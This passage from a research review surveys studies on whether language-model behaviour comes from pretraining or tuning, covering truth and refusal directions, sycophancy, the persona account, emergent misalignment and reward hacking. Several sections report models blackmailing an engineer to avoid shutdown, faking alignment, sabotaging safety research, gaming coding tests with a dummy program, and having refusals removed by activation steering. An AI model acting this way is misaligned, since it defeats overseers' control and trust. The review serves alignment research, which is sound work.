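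The important places were the city, the country and the last token, both before and after tuning. For Llama, the maps of the base model and the fully tuned model correlated at 0.98 or more on all seven sets of statements. The agreement is close, although the team made high correlations easier to reach by setting all values in the lower half of the range to zero, and single places still differed by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

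Activations from the base model almost always worked when researchers put them into the tuned model, but activations from the tuned model often failed in the base model. Tuning therefore seems to keep the old representations of facts usable while adding new ones. A correction to a fact in the base model may also work in its tuned versions.

Du and colleagues next looked for directions in activation space. Llama 3.1 8B represents a token in each layer with 4,096 numbers, which one can treat as the coordinates of a point. If the points for true statements tend to lie on one side of those for false statements, the line from one group to the other is a direction for truth:

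truth direction = average activation for true statements − average activation for false statements

This is the same kind of calculation as in the steering experiment on "thinks" and "goes to get". Researchers compare two directions by their cosine, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero.

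The truth directions of the base and tuned models were very similar. Similar directions may not work in the same way, so the team ran two tests of transfer. In the first, it used the base model's direction to classify statements as true or false from the tuned model's activations. The direction was derived from five sets of statements and tested on a sixth. For the fully tuned Llama, the base model's direction came within 4 points of the accuracy of the tuned model's own direction on all six sets, and was more accurate on three of them.

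In a second, causal test, the team added a direction to the tuned model's activations, or subtracted it, to make the model call a true statement false or a false one true. The base model's direction worked as well as the tuned model's own. It made the tuned Llama answer "false" with near certainty when asked whether Paris is in France.

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checked whether earlier results of this kind on Llama 2 could be explained by the wording of the statements, by training a classifier on the text alone. The classifier learned from statements about cities and was then tested on negated statements about Spanish words, where its accuracy was 50%, no better than guessing. The directions from the models' activations reached 96% and 99%.

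Truth directions are less universal than Du's results may suggest. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that an instruction to judge whether a statement is correct can change the direction considerably, so a test with one prompt format can miss differences that another would reveal. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that tuning changes how models represent sycophantic falsehoods, which agree with a user who is wrong. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama, classifiers trained on other kinds of true and false statements ranked a truthful answer above a sycophantic one 74% of the time in the base model and 62% in the chat model, where guessing would give 50%. Tuning seems to leave the representation of plain facts largely intact but to separate sycophantic falsehoods from other kinds.

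### Refusal, hints and confidence

Refusal gave a very different result. Du and colleagues calculated a refusal direction from the difference between harmful and harmless requests. They then removed it from the activations to suppress refusals of harmful requests, or added it to cause refusals of harmless ones. These are the shares of requests that the fully tuned Llama 3.1 8B refused:

| Direction used | Harmful requests, direction removed | Harmless requests, direction added |
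|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 0% |
| Its own | 1% | 100% |
| From the instruction-tuned version | 36% | 98% |
| From the base model | 95% | 8% |

The base model's refusal direction had almost no effect in the chat model, although earlier experiments had shown that a chat model's refusal direction works in its base model.

Two models were exceptions. Adding the base model's direction to the version of Llama with only instruction tuning made it refuse 85% of harmless requests, compared with 59% for the base model itself. Du and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning had made the model very ready to refuse and that later preference training reduced this. In a small Qwen 1.5 model, adding the base model's direction caused few new refusals, and Du and colleagues count this model as another failure of transfer. But removing the direction clearly worked, cutting refusals of harmful requests from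 85% to 13%.

Some of the failure in Llama could also come from the method. The base model had no chat format, so the team wrote a simple one. They also took the direction from the fourth-to-last token in the base model but from the last token in the tuned one. The difference in position can't explain the poor transfer in Gemma 2 9B, where the team used the same layer and position for both models.

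Other work supports the conclusion that tuning builds much of the refusal mechanism. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found a cosine similarity of about 0.15 between a base model's early refusal direction and the tuned model's. The similarity barely changed over 13 late pretraining checkpoints, so the base model was not gradually moving towards the later mechanism. A low cosine is weak evidence on its own, and less informative than the failed steering in Du's experiment, because *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found several distinct directions that raise the refusal rate equally well.

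Giving in to a hint also seems to come mostly from tuning. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, added misleading cues to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that the user believes the answer is C. They counted how often a model answered correctly without the cue but switched to the suggested wrong answer with it. The tuned Llama 3.1 8B switched about 5,950 times, and its base version switched 11 times. In Gemma, Mistral and OLMo 2, the base versions switched less than 4% as often as the tuned ones. The activations of these base versions also contained only a weak trace of the direction that the tuned models used.

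Qwen2.5 was the exception, since its base version switched 5,580 times and its tuned version only about 3,680. As with Qwen2, its developers had used earlier models to write some of the pretraining data, and had also used tuned models to filter it. Gupta and colleagues suggest this may be the reason but could not test it. If they are right, a trait that tuning created in one generation of models entered the next through pretraining.

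These results limit the claim that biases come from pretraining. Itzhak and colleagues studied general errors of judgement, which people make in many kinds of text. But a hint from a user matters mainly in a conversation with an assistant, and most base models have had little training as assistants.

Du and colleagues also looked for the cause of tuned models' overconfidence. They examined entropy neurons, units in the last layers that make the model's probabilities more or less spread out without changing which token is most likely. Of the ten clearest cases in each model, the base and tuned versions shared eight to ten, with nearly the same weights. The researchers concluded that these neurons don't explain the change in confidence. But they compared only the weights, not how strongly the neurons fire, so they would not have detected it if tuning had changed earlier layers and given the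 same neurons different input.

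## Whether good behaviour is set in pretraining or in tuning

Developers have mostly relied on post-training to make models honest and safe. That might be too late if the base model already leans towards good or bad behaviour. The concern is greatest for misaligned behaviour, which goes against what developers and users want, such as deceiving people or resisting shutdown. Pretraining text contains many descriptions of AI systems doing this, in science fiction and AI safety research.

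### Pretraining on documents about AI

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such text affects a model by comparing models that differed only in what their training text contained about AI. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of mid-training. One model got ordinary text. For another, the team removed documents about AI and about hostile non-human minds, roughly 9% of the pretraining text. Two more got ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. The AI chooses badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

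The test had 4,174 questions, which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from texts about AI safety. Each described a situation and offered two actions, with the misaligned one always useful to an AI that wanted power or survival. In one question, the model is designing its own successor. It can give the successor the developers' goals, or secretly make it loyal to the model's own. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions. The team wrote no documents for the other 1,503, which came from a textbook. These are the rates at which the base models chose the misaligned action, in per cent:

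| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 |
| Text about AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51 | 40 |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9 | 6 |

The documents about well-behaved AI had by far the largest effect, and the effect extended to questions the team had written nothing about. Tice and colleagues call this self-fulfilling alignment. The model learns from its training text how AI systems behave, and a prompt that begins "You are an AI assistant" then makes it answer accordingly.

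The team put the two options in both orders, so a model that ignored their content would choose the misaligned action half of the time. The ordinary model's 45% is therefore less alarming than it looks, because it reflects almost no preference. The model with added bad examples scored about the same as guessing. The good examples seem to have created a clear preference for the aligned action.

All four models then went through the same instruction tuning and DPO, with a recipe adapted from Olmo 3. With a system prompt that asked for helpful, honest and harmless answers, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the model with good examples chose it 9% of the time. The gap was 25 points, down from 36 before tuning, although the two measurements used different prompts. The model with bad examples ended up better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that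 later training may target bad behaviour more easily if the model has already seen it.

The safety data in post-training mostly concerned dangerous requests and toxic language, while the questions were about deception and power, so better-matched tuning might have closed more of the gap. The good examples also didn't have to come early. After post-training, a model that had seen them throughout pretraining chose badly 13.2% of the time. A model that had seen about a tenth as many, all in an extra billion tokens at the very end, chose badly 15.2% of the time. This result fits poorly with the idea that a model's character forms slowly over trillions of tokens.

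### From answers to actions

A multiple-choice question measures what a model says an AI would do. A model could learn from thousands of stories which answer to pick and still act differently when given real tools and a task to finish. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their test is simplistic in this way and that their models were too weak for a more realistic one.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a test of the same documents on a much more capable model, about the size of its reasoning model o4-mini. One copy trained on 340 million tokens about well-behaved AI, another on the same amount about badly behaved AI, and a third on neither. All three then had instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning questions, but no safety training.

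On Tice's own questions, the three models still scored in the expected order, though with smaller differences. On most tests of open conversation, the model with good documents and the model with bad ones scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the model with neither. When the models acted as agents, for example on an impossible coding task where they could cheat, their average scores did not differ significantly. Reward training had a larger effect than the documents, and scores on nearly all the conversation tests rose as it went on.

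Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had more success with different documents. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. They concluded that safety tuning had consisted almost entirely of chat, so in agentic situations the model fell back on what it had learned about AI from dramatic stories in pretraining. The models misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

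The team then trained a base model on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and on stories about admirable AI. The stories were not specifically about blackmail. After ordinary chat tuning, the blackmail rate was 19%, compared with 65% without the documents. In a smaller model, the benefit of constitutional documents also survived reinforcement learning. But that training rewarded harmless behaviour, so it would not be expected to remove the benefit, whereas OpenAI's rewarded only correct answers.

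Tuning data made a large difference too. Kutasov and colleagues tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant declined to do something unethical, but its misalignment rate fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. Conversations in which the assistant advised a user on the user's own dilemma worked just as well with far less data. The starting models and tests differed from those in the blackmail result, so we can't tell from these figures which stage matters more.

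### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers an explanation for why stories about other AI systems change what a model does, and notes that others had proposed it before. To predict a political speech, a forum quarrel or a novel, a model has to represent what different people believe and want. Pretraining therefore teaches it to simulate many characters, or personas, including fictional AI systems. Post-training refines one of them, the Assistant, whose side of the conversation the model writes.

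Each tuning example then works as evidence about who the Assistant is. The relevant question is what sort of character would give this response to this request. Training on the response makes the Assistant more like that character in other respects as well. In its strictest form, the idea is Bayes' rule:

P(character given response) ∝ P(character) × P(response given character)

Suppose a model initially gives a 98% probability to an honest programmer and 2% to a saboteur. The honest programmer would leave a security hole in 1% of programs by mistake, and the saboteur would put one in half of them. One example of insecure code raises the saboteur's probability to about 51%, and a second raises it to 98%. The saboteur presumably also lies and gives harmful advice, so the model would start doing both without having seen any examples of them in tuning.

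If the user had asked for insecure code, both characters might be equally likely to write it. The example would then not be evidence of which one is speaking, so the probabilities would stay at 98% and 2%.

Marks and colleagues think literal Bayesian updating is too strong a description of tuning. They defend the looser claim that the Assistant's traits explain most of what an AI assistant does and come from characters learned in pretraining. They cite Tice's experiment as support. Its results with good examples fit this claim well, but bad examples throughout pretraining did not make the tuned model worse. Only variants that added them later in training did.

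### Emergent misalignment

A better test comes from a result that Betley and colleagues published in 2025. They tuned models to answer simple programming requests with insecure code and not tell the user about the flaws. The models then gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, and said they wanted to harm people or take over the world. Researchers call this spread from narrow training to broadly bad behaviour emergent misalignment.

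The persona account explains the result by noting that someone who secretly plants security holes is more likely to be malicious in general. The result would be puzzling if tuning taught only the skill in the examples. The account also explains why training on the same code did not make the model broadly misaligned in the control condition, where the user's request explicitly asked for insecure code.

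The control result also fits an explanation other than the persona account. A model might learn to write insecure code only when someone asks for it, so the training wouldn't affect its answers to later questions that contain no such request. To tell the explanations apart, researchers have looked for representations of the characters inside the network.

An analysis of GPT-4o, described by Marks and colleagues, found an internal feature that became more active after this kind of tuning. It also responds to quotations from morally dubious characters in pretraining text. Strengthening the feature made the model behave worse, and weakening it improved the model's behaviour. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation in four open models. Adjusting a single feature could raise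 the misalignment rate of well-behaved models to as much as 62% and return misaligned models almost to normal.

They also found that tuning on relevant documents written by people did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but tuning on requests and answers that a model had written from the same content did. The account doesn't predict this difference, which suggests that a text's form, or the phrasing typical of models, matters as well as its subject. This might be because an answer in a conversation is evidence about the Assistant, while a document is evidence only about its author. If so, the account still holds, but it needs an extra rule about which texts count.

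Training a model to behave well in a few areas can also improve its behaviour in others. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, a 2026 study from the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tuned models to refuse requests in just two categories, harassment and illegal acts. The models also became safer in categories removed from the data. A model tuned on consequentialist answers, which judge acts by their results, came to agree more with consequentialist beliefs than with rule-based ones. But the training spread considerably further for some ethical outlooks than for others.

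Other researchers question whether a misaligned model has taken on a different character. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful tuning also damages the mechanisms that keep characters distinct and coherent. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that the persona account does not predict how coherent the new character will be. This is a weakness, because one can imagine a character to fit almost any pattern of behaviour.

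### Goals outside the persona and longer reward training

Marks and colleagues are unsure whether personas explain everything a tuned model does. Tuning might also give the network goals that belong to no character. For example, a model trained to keep users engaged might learn to switch to a new character whenever the user seems bored. The system as a whole would then work to hold the user's attention, even though no single character wanted to. A reward for user approval, which helped make GPT-4o sycophantic, might produce such a goal.

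One of their experiments suggests that tuning can also affect text the Assistant isn't supposed to be writing. They wrote a user's message that promised one of two tasks depending on a coin toss, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue the message. One task was a probability problem, which the model tends to choose, and the other was a plan to poison a city's water. The model continued with the coin result that led to the probability problem 88% of the time and with the other result 1% of the time. Across 50 such prompts, its base model typically gave both results about equal probability. The Assistant's preferences may have carried over to other characters, or the network may have acquired preferences of its own. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

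The other doubt is whether the account will still hold as reward training increases. Networks that start from random weights can learn to play chess and Go better than any person through reinforcement learning alone, so reward can produce goal-directed behaviour without a character to copy. Marks and colleagues expect this to become more likely with much larger post-training. They had not noticed their account becoming less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but this is an impression, not a measurement.

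### Misalignment from reward hacking

The main evidence that reward training shapes alignment itself comes from Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025). The team used coding environments from Anthropic's training in which a model could pass the tests without solving the problem. They told the models about possible tricks, either in the prompt or through synthetic documents, and rewarded them for passing. According to the summary in Jose and Stastny's *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), models that learned to cheat also sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to be aligned, although the reward depended only on their code.

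Those who emphasise tuning take this to show that a reward can undo good behaviour without anyone intending it. The same pretrained model ends up behaving well or badly depending on whether its coding tests have loopholes. Kutasov and colleagues partly agree, saying they don't believe their documents and stories would make a model less likely to learn reward hacking in environments that encourage it.

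Those who emphasise pretraining argue that learning to cheat on a test can lead to sabotage because pretraining has already linked these traits, as cheats in books and on the web often have other vices. MacDiarmid's team also found that a system prompt describing the cheating as acceptable largely prevented the spread to other bad behaviour. The models still cheated and earned the reward, but they didn't become broadly misaligned. This method, known as inoculation prompting, works like the request for insecure code in Betley's control. On this view, the reward makes a behaviour common, but which other traits come with it depends on pretraining.

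The result has proved hard to repeat outside Anthropic. Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute rebuilt the experiment with open models from the Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS families in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. The models consistently learned to cheat but did not consistently become broadly misaligned. In runs where synthetic documents had described the tricks, the Olmo models that learned to cheat had average misalignment rates between 5.7% and 12.8% over six tests. Most of this came from one test, in which a trading assistant can gain influence by framing a human colleague for breaking the law. One model did so 65% of the time. The documents alone had made two of the four models somewhat more misaligned before any reward training.

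Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, found even less misalignment. They trained Kimi K2.5 and the largest GPT-OSS model on many kinds of coding task with loopholes, and let the models discover the exploits themselves. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning, and in one case it replaced a basic system program with a dummy that always reported success. Both models also cheated more on unfamiliar tasks, but they scored close to zero on MacDiarmid's tests of misalignment, except on one test that Kimi had sometimes failed before training.

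Both models became broadly misaligned when Yudelson and Ivanov tuned them on bad examples instead. The researchers' best guess is that varied tasks taught the models a collection of tricks and not a general trait. They also think that synthetic documents about reward hacking may lead a model to treat it as one trait and connect it with a malicious character. That would support the case for pretraining, since the spread of misalignment would depend on associations learned from text. But when the researchers added a prompt to the later training that called cheating a clear sign of a misaligned model, the models kept cheating and still didn't become misaligned. The reward training may also have been too short or too poorly tuned to cause misalignment.

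### Changing what cheating implies

If misalignment spreads because pretraining has linked cheating to bad character, changing that link beforehand should stop the spread. Jose and Stastny tested this with the instruction-tuned Llama 3.3 70B. They trained it on about 56,000 documents, or 200 million tokens, written to present reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find faults in their tests. Afterwards, the model described reward hacking favourably, defended this view in debates and approved more of its own cheating.

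They then rewarded the model for passing tests that it could pass only by cheating. Their misalignment score runs from 0 to 1 and averages ten measures, most of them from conversations in which another model probes for bad behaviour.

- Without the documents, models that learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36.
- With an inoculation prompt during reward training, they scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.
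- With the documents and no such prompt, they scored between 0.37 and 0.55.

The documents had increased misalignment, even though the model seemed to believe them. Part of the increase appeared before reward training, on a test in which the model can use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system. When the researchers left that test out, the model with the documents still ended up more misaligned.

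In another experiment, Jose and Stastny wrote documents linking reward hacking to consequentialist ethics, a connection the model did not already make. After the model was trained on these documents and learned to cheat, it gave more consequentialist answers to moral questions. Neither the documents nor the cheating had this effect alone. Text added late in training can therefore determine what else changes when a model learns to cheat. They conclude that such text can create a new link more easily than it can override one from pretraining. They suspect that their documents about acceptable cheating strengthened the old link between reward hacking and misalignment.

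This is the clearest evidence so far that associations in the starting model determine how the effects of a reward spread. But it comes from one model and one set of 103 coding problems, and 200 million tokens is tiny compared with pretraining. The starting model had also gone through instruction tuning, which could partly explain the link between cheating and misalignment. The prompt's success is open to the same doubt as Betley's control, since the model may have learned to cheat only where a prompt permits it.

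### When documents and tuning examples conflict

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models with identical alignment tuning can adopt different values if they first train on documents about different specifications, which are written descriptions of how a model should behave. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) examined how easily later training overrides what models learn from such documents.

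Researchers invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading ships, either by following a charter that shares the work fairly or by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about the charter and then on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the cheapest option led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers repeated the tuning with 164 of the examples (2%) changed to favour the cheapest crew over the charter, that figure fell to 13%.

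Both results fit the persona account. If a fair character and a greedy one are equally likely to produce a tuning example, that example leaves the odds between them as pretraining set them. If the greedy character is twice as likely to produce it, ten such examples shift the odds by a factor of about 1,000, and 164 would overwhelm almost any starting point. On this account, pretraining can influence character a lot where tuning is ambiguous, but very little where it is clear.

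The model's statements fit the idea of a consistent greedy character less well. After the 164 examples, it still explained the charter correctly and claimed to prefer following rules to making a profit about as often as before, which such a character would be unlikely to do unless it were lying. Baines and colleagues saw a similar gap between statements and choices when they replaced the tuning examples with reward training on another model, Gemma 4. Without written reasoning, training on the documents made the model 34% more likely to follow the charter after supervised examples, but only 8% more likely after reward training. A version that reasoned first sometimes quoted the charter and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. The setting is artificial, and most conditions had only one training run, but only asking the model about its values would not have revealed the change in its behaviour.

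### Rewards for good character

Reward training can also improve behaviour broadly. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) mixed a small amount of data on traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare into OpenAI's usual reward training. They used no synthetic documents beforehand. On 44 of 53 tests, including tests of deception and reward hacking, the new model did better than one that had the same amount of reward training without these data. Rewarding good behaviour only in conversations about health also improved behaviour on other subjects.

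The improvement was fairly robust. Prompts that told the model to play a harmful character affected it less, while prompts for helpful behaviour worked as well as before. The team also tuned it on bad medical advice, which normally causes emergent misalignment, and its behaviour on other subjects worsened far less than a comparison model's. But the comparison model had received no reinforcement learning, so ordinary reward training might have given the same protection. Tice and colleagues had tried and failed to prevent emergent misalignment with their documents about well-behaved AI.

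Jagadeesh and colleagues suggest that rewards can entrench a good persona. If so, the persona account would be compatible with a large role for reward training, since pretraining could supply the character while rewards determine how firmly the model keeps to it. But the experiment doesn't show that the good traits came from the model's own pretraining. The reward may also have carried values from an earlier model's pretraining, as reward models can. To separate these sources, researchers would have to apply the same reward training to base models pretrained on different text, and none of these experiments does this at the scale of a frontier model.
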